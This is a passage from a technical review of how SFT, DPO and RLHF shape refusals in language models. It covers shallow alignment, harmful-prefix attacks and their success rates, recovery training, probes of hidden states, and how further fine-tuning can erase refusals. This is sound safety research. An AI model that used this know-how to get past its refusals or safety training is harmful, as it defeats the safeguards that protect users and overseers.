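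Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a quantity that changes under such a rewriting is a property of one set of weights, not of the model's function. By that standard, a raw distance between harmful and harmless prompts means little, but an angle between two directions at the same layer can be meaningful. The standard also applies to experiments that change hidden states. Yao and colleagues point out that Arditi and colleagues use the full length of the refusal vector when they add it to hidden states, but only its direction when they remove it. In the doubled network, the same addition would have about half the effect, while the removal would work as before.

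### What a refusal requires of the final hidden state

Training on outputs does imply one geometric condition. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final hidden state, a set-up that *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) analyses in detail. The gap between the logits of "refuse" and "comply" is therefore the dot product of the hidden state with the difference between the two tokens' vectors. The hidden states where this gap is zero form a plane. If training has made "refuse" more probable than "comply" on a prompt, the final hidden state for that prompt lies on the refusal side of the plane.

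This constrains the hidden state very little. Suppose that "refuse" has the vector (1, 1) and "comply" has (0, 1). The difference is (1, 0), so the gap equals the first entry of the hidden state and does not depend on the second.

| Final hidden state | Logit of "refuse" | Logit of "comply" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 100) | 102 | 100 | 2 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| (−0.1, 0) | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

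The first two states are 100 units apart, yet in both "refuse" is 7.4 times as probable as "comply". The last two are 0.2 apart and lie on opposite sides of the plane. With these token vectors, the model would refuse 52% of the time in one and 48% in the other. With token vectors fifty times as long, the gaps would be +5 and −5, and the model would refuse 99.3% of the time in one and 0.7% in the other.

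Hidden states in real models can't be as far apart as the example suggests. After a final RMSNorm, a hidden state with 4,096 entries has a length of 64 (before a learned rescaling of each entry), so no two states can be more than 128 apart. They can still be 100 apart and have the same gap. For example, both could extend about 40 units in the direction that sets the gap, while one extends 50 units in a perpendicular direction and the other 50 units the opposite way.

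The rest of the vocabulary matters too, because moving a hidden state by 100 units would probably change the logits of many tokens other than "refuse" and "comply". In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) state exactly how far matching token probabilities constrain hidden states. If two models agree on the probability of every token after every input, and their hidden states and token vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then their final hidden states match up to an invertible linear map, which can still stretch distances and change angles.

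Refusal training rewards a high probability for the refusals in the training data, which is a weaker condition than agreement on every token. Nielsen and colleagues prove that, under this weaker condition, two models can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect loss even though no linear map relates their final hidden states. Their construction shuffles the token vectors among the tokens and moves each hidden state to point towards the new vector of its correct token. Lengthening all the token vectors then makes both models assign almost all probability to the same answers. They also found image classifiers that performed about equally well with quite different representations. However, wider networks had more similar representations in experiments on artificial data, so large language models may vary less than the theorem allows.

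The condition also applies only to the final hidden state. It does not directly restrict the states in earlier layers, where researchers often measure refusal directions, because the remaining layers can still transform them. The distance between two states in an earlier layer is an unreliable guide to the effect on outputs. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, removed 10% of the directions in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they chose the directions whose removal disturbed the hidden states least, the KL divergence from the original outputs was 0.75. When they also accounted for how sensitive the outputs were to each direction, it was 0.40, even though this method disturbs the hidden states more. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the two figures were much closer, at 0.19 and 0.17.

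### The KL penalty is also a condition on outputs

The KL penalty in RLHF limits how far the model's outputs drift from the reference model's, but it doesn't directly constrain hidden states. For example, suppose the only change to the model is that an attention head's value vectors are multiplied by an invertible matrix M, and the head's output projection cancels M. The outputs stay the same, so the penalty is zero however much M stretches the value vectors.

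*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO imposes the KL constraint only implicitly, through the reference model. The reference model's hidden states affect the loss only through the probabilities it assigns to the two responses.

A small penalty does not guarantee similar hidden states either, because the proof by Nielsen and colleagues also applies when the KL divergence between models is tiny. Raising β probably does limit how far hidden states move in practice, since most changes to the weights also change the outputs. This limit is a side effect, and its size depends on the model and the data.

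### Training changes hidden states anyway

SFT and DPO both change how the model represents requests, because the gradient passes from the loss back through the logits and all the hidden states, and training adjusts the weights in every layer. The hidden states lack an explicit constraint only in the sense that no term in either loss sets a target for how they are arranged.

The example with two tokens shows how a regular arrangement can arise without a target for the hidden states. Suppose a harmful prompt has the final hidden state (0, 3) and a harmless one has (0, −1). Both have a logit gap of zero, so each token has a probability of 0.5. SFT on a refusal pushes the logit of "refuse" by +0.5 and that of "comply" by −0.5. This pushes the hidden state by 0.5 × (1, 1) − 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0.5, 0). For the harmless prompt, where the training example is an answer, the push is (−0.5, 0). In a real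 model, the hidden states move only indirectly, through the weights. If they moved by exactly these amounts, the difference between the two prompts' hidden states would go from (0, 4) to (1, 4).

The 4 comes from the starting model, whose hidden states already differed between the two prompts in a way unrelated to refusing, and the 1 comes from training. When the refusals to several harmful prompts open with the same token, training pushes the hidden states for those prompts in the same direction, so a dataset of similar refusals can shift many prompts together. DPO on a pair that begins with these two tokens also pushes in that direction. Either kind of training can therefore increase a difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts.

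However, neither method pushes the hidden states of the two groups of prompts towards any particular distance from each other. Once the model refuses with a probability of 0.99, the SFT push has fallen to a fiftieth of its initial size, regardless of how far apart the groups are. A geometric term would keep pushing until they reached the set distance, even if the model already refused every harmful request.

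Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured such changes in Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model. Chopra fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, then compared its hidden states before and after SFT using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was 0.998 at layer 7 of 26 and 0.980 at layer 22, so the directions of the hidden states barely changed. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few of about 262,000 features. The similarity of these descriptions was 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22. Features switch on at a threshold, so a small change in a hidden state can change its description a lot. Even so, the result suggests that hidden states can change in ways that matter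 while their cosine similarity stays high.

The changes were also quite regular. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 89% of the variance in how the hidden states moved. The figure was between 68% and 79% for three tasks unrelated to safety, so much of this regularity seems to come from fine-tuning in general rather than from learning to refuse. Jain and colleagues also found that safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters after safety training, although none of the losses they studied contains a term for clusters.

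Three things besides the loss formula can produce such patterns. Most of the arrangement of hidden states comes from the starting model, and fine-tuning usually changes it only slightly. The data determine which prompts training pushes in similar directions. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, determines which of the many low-loss networks training reaches. Changing any of the three may change the hidden states, even with the same loss formula.

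### What follows for how long refusals last

Two networks can refuse equally often and still respond differently to further training. Suppose the gap between "refuse" and "comply" is the product of two weights, *v* and *o*, which stand in for a value matrix and an output matrix. Network A has *v* = 1 and *o* = 1. Network B has *v* = 10 and *o* = 0.1, which is the same change as inserting M = 10. The gap is 1 in both, so their outputs and loss are the same.

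Now suppose that someone fine-tunes both networks on data that push the gap down. In plain gradient descent, the step for *v* is proportional to *o* and the step for *o* is proportional to *v*. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a push of −1 on the gap, one step has these effects:

| Network | *v* after one step | *o* after one step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| B | 9.999 | 0 | 0 |

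Network A kept 98% of its gap, and network B lost all of it. The contrast depends on the optimiser. Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, would take a first step of 0.01 on both weights and leave gaps of 0.98 and 0.90.

More generally, Zhao and colleagues show that weights related by a symmetry have the same loss but can have different gradients, so training can take them along different paths. Nguyen and Montúfar show that some of these differences persist. If the training steps are infinitely small, *v*² − *o*² never changes, so it stays at 0 for network A and at 99.99 for network B. They prove the corresponding conservation law for the matrices of an attention layer. In a language model they trained with finite steps, the law held approximately while the model learnt, but it could break down for some weights over long training.

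So a low SFT or DPO loss does not guarantee that refusals will survive. Neither loss would have favoured network A over network B, nor would a KL penalty, even though one network would retain its refusals much better than the other.

Refusals taught by these methods are not necessarily fragile. Network A lost little even though it had no geometric constraint. Network B is an extreme case, chosen to make the arithmetic visible, and a real model's starting weights and optimiser may well lead to something closer to A. Output training can also leave a safety margin, because SFT continues to widen the gap after "refuse" has become the most probable token, and a wider gap usually takes more training to reverse. Developers can't tell from the loss how much protection this gives in a particular model. They have to fine-tune a copy on other data and count the refusals that remain.

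## The view that both methods leave refusals shallow

Some researchers think the differences between SFT and preference optimisation matter little for safety, because both methods mainly teach a model to open its response to a harmful request with a refusal, and leave the rest of its behaviour close to the base model's. On this view, refusals weaken under either method whenever a response has begun in some other way.

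### Where in a response the model changes

The view rests on comparing an aligned model with its base model one token at a time. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) did this for three pairs of models by checking how the base model ranked each token that the aligned model had chosen. A position counted as unshifted if the base model also ranked the token first, and as significantly shifted if it ranked the token below third.

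Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, applied a similar comparison to harmful requests and gave shallow alignment its name. They used a model without working safeguards to generate a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests in HEx-PHI. At every position in these answers, they computed the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of an aligned model and those of its base model, using the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma as the aligned models. For both, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, when the aligned model predicted the next token much as its base model would.

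Training can make a harmful answer rare by changing only the probabilities of its opening tokens, because the probability of the full answer is the product of its token probabilities. If training lowers the probability of the first token from 0.6 to 0.001, the full answer becomes 600 times less likely, even if every later probability stays the same.

A base model can also complete a refusal once it is given the opening words. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its response had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught both models how a refusal continues, so safety training only had to supply the opening. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fixing just the first token of the response,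 to one with which the model usually begins its refusals, substantially reduced harmful output in four chat models. For Llama 2 the token was "I", which can also begin a helpful answer, so its effect must depend on the request that precedes it.

Qi and colleagues explain why neither method would correct this shallowness. People who write refusals for SFT do not naturally start with half a harmful answer and then break off. In RLHF, the model learns from its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. Gu and colleagues add that the KL constraint in RLHF and DPO encourages small changes, and that the refusals in training data tend to open with the same few phrases.

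Both chat models had gone through SFT and RLHF, so these measurements show only that the combination left refusals shallow. The claim that each method alone would do so needs support from either a theory or a comparison of models trained with only one method each.

### Training a model to recover

If shallowness comes from what the training examples leave out, adding the missing examples should reduce it. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse straight after the request. The rest of the time, they put 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer first and trained the model to refuse from there. They also mixed in ordinary requests, with answers from the original model, to preserve the model's other behaviour.

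The training raised the KL divergence at later positions in harmful answers. When a response already had a harmful opening, the attack success rate fell from between 42% and 57%, depending on the opening's length, to between 3% and 5%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Qi and colleagues applied this training to a finished Llama 2 chat model, so the result does not show what would happen if a developer used such examples from the start.

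Lyu and colleagues later ran a control in which they fine-tuned the same chat model on ordinary refusals alone. With harmful openings of 25 tokens, the ASR was 75.3% after this training and 3.8% after training on recovery examples. They counted any continuation without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, which probably inflates both figures. But both runs used the SFT loss and differed only in the position from which the model learnt to refuse. This is good evidence that the depth of refusals depends on the examples as well as the objective.

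Recovery training also becomes less effective as the harmful opening gets longer. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the ASR rose from 3.8% to 20.9% when the opening grew to 100 tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that had received similar training. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the model refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the benchmark, while the ordinary version refused in at most 1.3%.

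### Why later tokens might receive little training

Lyu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why SFT and DPO would both concentrate on the opening. They assume that the base model has autoregressive consistency, the tendency to continue the kind of text it has started, on both refusals and harmful answers. Formally, a model has this property on a set of responses if, for any small number ε, there is a position after which it gives every next token in those responses a probability above 1 − ε.

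The argument next uses the softmax Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each token's probability changes with each logit. For a token with probability *p*, the entry for its own logit is *p*(1 − *p*). For two different tokens with probabilities *p* and *s*, the entry is −*ps*. If one token has nearly all the probability, every entry is close to zero, so small changes to the logits barely change the probabilities.

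The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures the overall size of the matrix. In the earlier three-token example, where "refuse", "comply" and "other" had probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the norm is 0.41. At a later position with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 0.03.

Lyu and colleagues prove that at late positions the norm is always below √(2ε). The argument uses the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its own axes:

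1. All the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so squaring them cannot make them larger.
2. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. It is therefore at most the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the diagonal entries.
3. The diagonal entries add up to one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Since one probability is above 1 − ε, this is less than 1 − (1 − ε)², and so less than 2ε.
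4. Taking the square root gives √(2ε).

The weights affect the probabilities only through the logits. If the logits change with the weights at a rate of at most *C*, the probabilities change at a rate of at most *C*√(2ε). The SFT loss uses the logarithm of a probability, and the gradient of that logarithm is the probability's gradient divided by the probability. A late token therefore contributes at most *C*√(2ε)/(1 − ε) to the gradient, which is about 0.2*C* when ε = 0.02.

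The square root makes this bound loose. The eigenvalues are all non-negative, so the norm is also at most their sum, which is below 2ε. In the example with ε = 0.02, the bound from the proof is 0.2, the tighter bound is 0.04 and the true norm is 0.03.

The same reasoning applies to DPO. Its push is the SFT push for the refusal minus the SFT push for the harmful answer, multiplied by β × σ(−*m*). This factor is the same for early and late tokens, so it does not change the balance between them. By assumption, the late tokens contribute little to either SFT push.

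Suppose a refusal is 20 tokens long and its first token has a probability of 0.2 in the base model. The SFT push on the correct token's logit is one minus that token's probability, so the push at the first position is 0.8. The table compares this with the total push over the other 19 positions.

| Probability of each later token | Push at each later position | Total over 19 positions | First token's share of all pushes |
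|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 8% |

In the first row, one token receives two-thirds of the training signal, as the theory predicts. In the second row, most of the signal is in the later tokens. These totals are only a rough guide to how the weights change, because the effects of different positions can cancel out.

### How well the assumption holds

Measured probabilities are much closer to the second row. Lyu and colleagues gave 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, to two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at about 0.5. The researchers call this a soft version of their assumption.

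The theorem gives no useful bound at a probability of 0.5. The Frobenius norm of a softmax Jacobian never exceeds 0.5, so the bound √(2ε) is informative only if ε is below 0.125 and the next token has a probability above 0.875. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the norm is 0.45, slightly higher than at the first token of the example. An average probability of 0.5 also means an average SFT push of 0.5, even if some tokens are nearly certain and others are not, so the signal cannot be weak on average.

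Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is already high for ordinary language, where many wordings are equally good. This is a reasonable point about what the later tokens teach. If the base model hesitates between "I can't assist with that" and "I can't help with that", SFT will push it towards the wording in the data. The gradient is large, but it mainly changes the phrasing and has little effect on whether the model refuses. However, their argument requires a theory that distinguishes changes in phrasing from changes in whether the model refuses, and theirs counts every change in probability alike.

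The theorem also holds only if the training run is short or the learning rate is small. Each update makes late tokens slightly less certain, so ε grows a little. Lyu and colleagues limit the learning rate so that the late probabilities stay within a chosen tolerance throughout the run. Suppose ε starts at 0.02 and the tolerance is 0.1. If the logits at the first token respond to the weights no more strongly than *C*, those logits can move a distance of at most about 0.29. In the three-token example, that would raise the probability of refusing from 0.20 to only about 0.27. A run that teaches refusal would usually exceed the limit. So the theorem describes where the training signal falls when the base model is very sure of later tokens, but it does not guarantee that a fully trained model's refusals will be shallow.

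The argument that both methods leave refusals shallow is weaker for DPO than for SFT. SFT on ordinary refusals never trains the model on the later tokens of a harmful answer. DPO does, because the rejected response contains them, and at a probability of 0.5 it can make them appreciably less likely. Whether this makes DPO deeper in practice is an empirical question. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) compared DPO on full responses with DPO on responses cut to between a half and a quarter of their length, using general preference data. It concluded that most of the information about which response is better lies in the early part. That supports the idea that DPO acts mainly on the early part of a response, although a quarter of a long response is far more than a few tokens.

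### Reinforcement learning and the point where harm is settled

The theorem does not cover RLHF, but Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming near-certain tokens. Young considers an objective that penalises a response's expected harm and the trained model's KL divergence from the base model. At each position, the training signal from the harm penalty depends on how much the choice of the next token changes the expected harm. The harm penalty's effect on a token has the same form as in the earlier RLHF example, with lower expected harm in place of higher reward.

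Young defines the harm horizon as the last position at which a token can still affect how harmful the response is. After it, every token leads to the same expected harm, so the penalty provides no signal, even if the next token is very uncertain. For example, a model could spread its probability across ten ways of phrasing the next sentence, and the signal would be zero if all ten were equally harmful. The first theory does not make this distinction between phrasing and refusing.

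Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective and that better optimisation would not fix it. This is true if the opening determines whether the response is harmful. But a model that begins a harmful answer can still break off, and a response that breaks off early may be harmless. Suppose that the reference model breaks off after a harmful opening with a probability of 0.01, and that the reward is +1 if it does and −1 if it does not. By the formula for the best RLHF model, the trained model should break off 36% of the time with β = 0.5 and almost always with β = 0.1. In this example, the best solution is deep alignment, both for RLHF and for DPO, which derives from the same formula.

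RLHF is unlikely to teach a model to break off after a harmful opening, because it barely reinforces what the model rarely samples. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of breaking off after such an opening, and that breaking off scores a harm of 0 and continuing scores 1. The push towards breaking off is then 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. If only one response in a hundred has a harmful opening, the average push falls to about 0.0001. SFT on a recovery example starts with a push of 0.99. The lack of suitable samples therefore explains shallow refusals in RLHF better than the objective itself does.

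### What changes at later positions

Models do change at later positions. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, repeated the KL measurement on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and found a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at later ones. A divergence of 0.5 is not negligible, since two equally likely tokens would have to shift to 95% and 5% to produce it.

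The shift may have little to do with safety. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, and most were punctuation, formatting and common words. Young's theory allows for this too. Training the opening also disturbs later predictions because all positions share the same weights, but Young shows that under the theory's assumptions this disturbance is unrelated to harm. Young therefore proposes measuring both the KL divergence and how likely the model is to start a refusal at each position, since a model could differ from its base model everywhere and still be no better at breaking off an answer.

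That caution applies to recent reports of deeper alignment. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models for safety with rewards that a program can verify, and reports a KL divergence that is high throughout the response on safety data but low on general data. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment before it decides how to respond. In that model, the divergence spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. Both results are evidence against the idea that safety training can alter only the first few tokens. They also suggest that the response format matters, because training can affect a model's behaviour at more points if the model has to reason about a request before answering.

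### Shallow outputs and deep recognition

A model that fails to break off a harmful answer may still encode in its hidden states that the answer is harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested this on chat models from several families, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. They stopped the responses in harmful and harmless conversations every 25 tokens, up to 500. At each stop they inserted the template tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and recorded the hidden state there. A linear classifier using these states distinguished harmful from harmless responses with more than 99.5% accuracy. When tested on other harmful answers, it still flagged nearly all of them after 2,500 tokens.

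The choice of token made a large difference. Classifiers that used the hidden state of the last token the model wrote did consistently worse than those that used the inserted tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the response grew longer, harmful and harmless responses became easier to separate at the inserted tokens but harder to separate at the last written token. The model's computation contained information about whether the response was harmful, but during ordinary generation this information was not clearly represented at the token from which the model predicts the next one.

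A linear classifier's success does not prove that safety training created the signal it detects. The model could have learned to recognise harmful text in pretraining, and 500 tokens of a harmful answer contain plenty of evidence. Two separate safety classifiers, given only the text, caught between 91% and 99.6% of the harmful answers at that length. The linear classifier's success also does not show that the model uses the same information when it generates text.

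Zhang and colleagues' other experiment provides stronger evidence on this point because it used no classifier. They inserted the same template tokens and let the model continue. When they did this after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model refused between 79% and 94% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with at most 1.3% without the insertion. The model could evidently connect what it had written to a refusal once the tokens prompted it to. But those tokens mark the beginning of a turn, where safety training teaches models to refuse. The result therefore fits the claim that refusals are tied to openings, but contradicts the stronger claim that the model has lost track of harm by the middle of a response.

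Models also differ in how reliably recognising harm leads to refusal. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the classifier flagged nearly every harmful answer, but the inserted tokens restored refusals less reliably than in models with stronger safety training. The choice of training objective could therefore matter. Two methods could produce the same opening and the same KL profile but differ in how well they connect recognising harm to refusing, and comparing output probabilities on a fixed set of harmful answers would not reveal this difference.

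## The view that preference optimisation separates harmful from harmless requests better

Some researchers expect preference optimisation to move the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests further apart than SFT does, which should make refusals more robust. They expect the contrast between a refusal and a harmful answer to produce this separation, even though the loss contains no geometric term.

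### Why DPO could push further than SFT

Suppose a model has only two possible responses, "refuse" and "comply", and gives them equal logits before training. Let *g* be the amount by which the "refuse" logit exceeds the "comply" logit during training. The SFT push on "refuse" is one minus its probability, which equals σ(−*g*). In DPO the margin is β*g*, so the push is β × σ(−β*g*). The table shows both pushes as *g* grows, with β = 0.1.

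| Gap *g* | Probability of refusing | SFT push, relative to its start | DPO push, relative to its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 24% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1% | 76% |
| 20 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 24% |

SFT barely changes the model once it refuses reliably. DPO keeps widening the gap in log-probability between the refusal and the harmful answer, because its loss measures that gap relative to the reference model and, with a small β, falls slowly as the gap grows. The gap depends on the final hidden state, so a larger gap usually means that the hidden state has moved further towards the refusal side. If the data also contain harmless requests with a refusal as the rejected response, DPO pushes their hidden states away from the refusal side, even if the model already answers them.

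This allows DPO to separate the two groups further, but does not guarantee that it will. The margin can grow while the first token barely changes, as happened with the Portuguese model that refused nothing.

### Three methods on an artificial language

Jain and colleagues ran the experiment that did most to establish this view. They trained small transformers, with about three million parameters, on an artificial language in which they controlled what made an input unsafe. Each input had two task tokens, which represented verbs such as "design", and 15 to 25 text tokens, which represented the things to be designed. A grammar generated the text tokens. Each task token specified a rule for replacing every text token with another, and the correct answer was the text after both rules had been applied.

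The researchers split part of the grammar into two halves. Of the ten task tokens in the safety training, two were always safe, two were always unsafe, and six were safe with text from one half and unsafe with text from the other. The model therefore had to consider both the task and the text to recognise most unsafe inputs. A refusal was a string of identical "null" tokens.

The experiment compared three kinds of safety training, each starting from the same instruction-tuned model. SFT used only the correct outputs, which were nulls for unsafe inputs and ordinary answers for safe ones. DPO used the same outputs as preferred responses and added rejected ones, which were answers for unsafe inputs and nulls for safe ones. Unlearning subtracted a small multiple of the loss on the rejected response from the SFT loss, which lowers that response's probability. With the higher of two learning rates,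 all three models gave the right kind of output for at least 98.6% of ordinary inputs, safe or unsafe.

To see whether the models also differed internally, the researchers averaged each MLP's activations over safe inputs and over unsafe inputs. They then scored each input by its distance from the unsafe average minus its distance from the safe average. In the earlier two-number example, the harmful average was (5, 6) and the harmless average was (2, 2). A prompt at (4, 5) is 1.41 from the first and 3.61 from the second, so its score is −2.2, which places it in the harmful group. The separation is the average score of safe inputs minus that of unsafe inputs.

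DPO and unlearning separated the safe and unsafe groups more than SFT did, mainly in the deeper layers. Doubling every activation would double this measure of separation, so longer vectors could explain part of the difference. But k-means, which sorts points into clusters without seeing their labels and is unaffected by such a doubling, also recovered the two groups better after DPO and unlearning than after SFT.

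The two stronger methods, DPO and unlearning, both push the model away from the rejected response, but only DPO uses a reference model. The push was slight in this version of DPO. Standard DPO uses one β for both responses, but this version gave the preferred response a weight of 0.1 and the rejected response 0.01 in the main run. That made it closer to SFT than standard DPO is, yet it still separated harmful from harmless inputs more than SFT did.

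### A weight change that acts on unsafe inputs

Jain and colleagues traced the clusters to ΔW, the change that safety training makes to an MLP's first weight matrix, W. They found that ΔW responds mainly to unsafe inputs, and that its output lies mostly in directions where W produces little output.

A small example shows how this creates clusters. Let W turn (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*, 0). An unsafe input (1, 0) and a safe input (0, 1) both become (1, 0), so the model can't tell them apart after this step. Suppose training then adds ΔW, which turns (*x*, *y*) into (0, 3*x*). Under W + ΔW, the safe input still becomes (1, 0), but the unsafe input becomes (1, 3), which differs in a direction that W left unused.

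The shape of the unsafe cluster also changed. The researchers computed the covariance matrix of each group's activations, which records how they vary around their average, and its singular values, which give the variance along each principal direction. After DPO, most of the variation among unsafe inputs lay along one direction, with the top singular value making up about 62% of the total, compared with only 12% for safe inputs. SFT and unlearning showed the same trend, so it does not distinguish DPO from SFT.

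They also measured sensitivity, which is how fast the model's highest logit changes when the input changes slightly. Safety training lowered sensitivity for unsafe inputs and raised it for safe ones, and the drop was larger with DPO and unlearning. Lower sensitivity should make it harder to overturn a refusal with small changes to the input. However, every refusal in this experiment was the same string of nulls, which a model can produce with little sensitivity to the details of the input. Refusals in natural language vary more, so the effect may be weaker for them.

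Jain and colleagues connect their findings to a 2024 case study of DPO and toxic text, in which Lee and colleagues concluded that a model trained with DPO learns to bypass the activations that correspond to toxic regions. Because the model bypasses these regions rather than removing them, the toxic text could return if something led the activations back to one.

### A difference of degree

Jain and colleagues then scaled the weight change directly, using the weights W + αΔW, where α = 0 gives the model before safety training, α = 1 gives the trained model and α = 1.5 makes the weight change 50% larger. Raising α above 1 made the SFT model more robust to attacks, and it still handled safe inputs well. When they moved gradually from the SFT model's weights to the unlearning model's, the attack success rate also fell gradually. SFT seems to produce much the same change as the stronger methods,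 but a smaller one.

At the higher learning rate, the three models followed unsafe instructions at these rates when the researchers disguised the inputs:

| Type of disguised input | SFT | DPO | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safe task and one unsafe task | 88.1% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Text drawn from both halves of the grammar | 100% | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| A task token absent from safety training | 100% | 96.1% | 98.5% |

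The push away from rejected answers helped a great deal against the first type but hardly at all against the other two. For all three types, the activations of successful attacks were close to those of safe inputs, and ΔW barely acted on them. So better separation of ordinary inputs does not protect a model from harmful inputs whose activations fall in the safe cluster.

Results on ordinary unsafe inputs may explain DPO's advantage. The SFT model scored 99.8% for producing nulls and 51.6% for following the instruction. These scores can't describe the same outputs, so the second test probably supplied the earlier tokens of the harmful answer and checked whether the model continued it. The DPO model scored 11.8% on that test. If this reading is right, DPO made the model more likely to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun, as one would expect from a loss that also trains on the later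 tokens of harmful answers. The rates for disguised inputs would then overstate how often the models comply when no part of the answer is supplied.

To check the results on real models, the researchers compared the chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) with their base models, using short requests made of a verb and an object. The chat models formed clearer clusters. But they had been trained with several methods in turn, and Meta had not released a Llama 2 model with instruction tuning alone. The comparison therefore supports the claim that post-training creates clusters, but it does not show whether SFT or preference optimisation creates more of them. The evidence on that question comes from the three-million-parameter models.

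### Preference losses as measures of difference

Haldar and colleagues offer a theory of why preference optimisation would separate harmful from harmless requests. They treat the preferred responses as samples from an "aligned" distribution and the rejected ones as samples from an "unaligned" distribution. Their main result links several preference losses to divergences, which measure how different two distributions are.

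The link is easiest to see for KTO, a relative of DPO that uses responses labelled good or bad one at a time instead of in pairs. KTO turns the implicit reward of each response into a score between 0 and 1, and its loss is

1 − (average score of aligned responses − average score of unaligned responses).

Suppose the aligned distribution gives "refuse", "comply" and "other" probabilities of 0.9, 0 and 0.1, and the unaligned distribution gives them 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The best scores are 1 for "refuse", which is more common among aligned responses, and 0 for the other two. The average score is then 0.9 for aligned responses and 0.1 for unaligned ones, so the lowest possible loss is 0.2. The difference between the averages, 0.8, is the total variation distance between the distributions, which would be 1 if they had no responses in common.

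BCO, which also uses single labelled responses, trains a classifier to predict the label. Its lowest loss is ln 4 minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also has a fixed maximum. For DPO, Haldar and colleagues prove only that the lowest loss is at least some negative multiple of the total variation distance. The DPO loss is never negative, so this bound adds no information.

They therefore studied DPO by simulation, using two bell curves at varying distances. As the curves moved apart, the measure based on DPO levelled off before the others. This is because BCO's loss scores one response at a time, while DPO's compares a response from each distribution, which makes the two distributions easier to tell apart. If the dataset pairs responses at random, DPO's measure at a given distance equals BCO's at 1.41 times that distance. With the curves two standard deviations apart, BCO's measure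 has reached about 49% of its maximum and DPO's about 72%. Once most pairs are easy to tell apart, little loss is left to drive further training. Haldar and colleagues conclude that DPO is a relatively poor choice for safety, and propose KLDO, whose loss estimates the KL divergence between the two distributions and has no such ceiling.

However, the divergence in these results is a property of the training data, so a dataset of refusals and harmful answers has the same divergence whichever model one trains on it. A loss "estimates" the divergence in the sense that one could work out from a perfectly trained model's loss how different the responses in the data are. This does not mean that training increases the distance between anything inside the model.

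### The theorem concerns outputs

A second theorem is meant to close this gap. Let *R* be a response's probability in the aligned distribution divided by its probability in the unaligned one. Haldar and colleagues call a method alignment consistent if its best model multiplies the reference probability of each response by an amount that never falls as *R* rises. They prove that KTO, BCO and KLDO are alignment consistent, and expect that DPO is too. They then show that a certain classifier, built from the best model of any alignment consistent method, always separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

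The theorem does not cover hidden states, because the classifier uses only the probabilities of responses. The theorem also assumes part of what it is meant to prove. The classifier averages over responses more typical of answers than of refusals if the prompt is harmless, and over responses more typical of refusals if it is harmful, so one must already know which kind of prompt it is to choose the right set.

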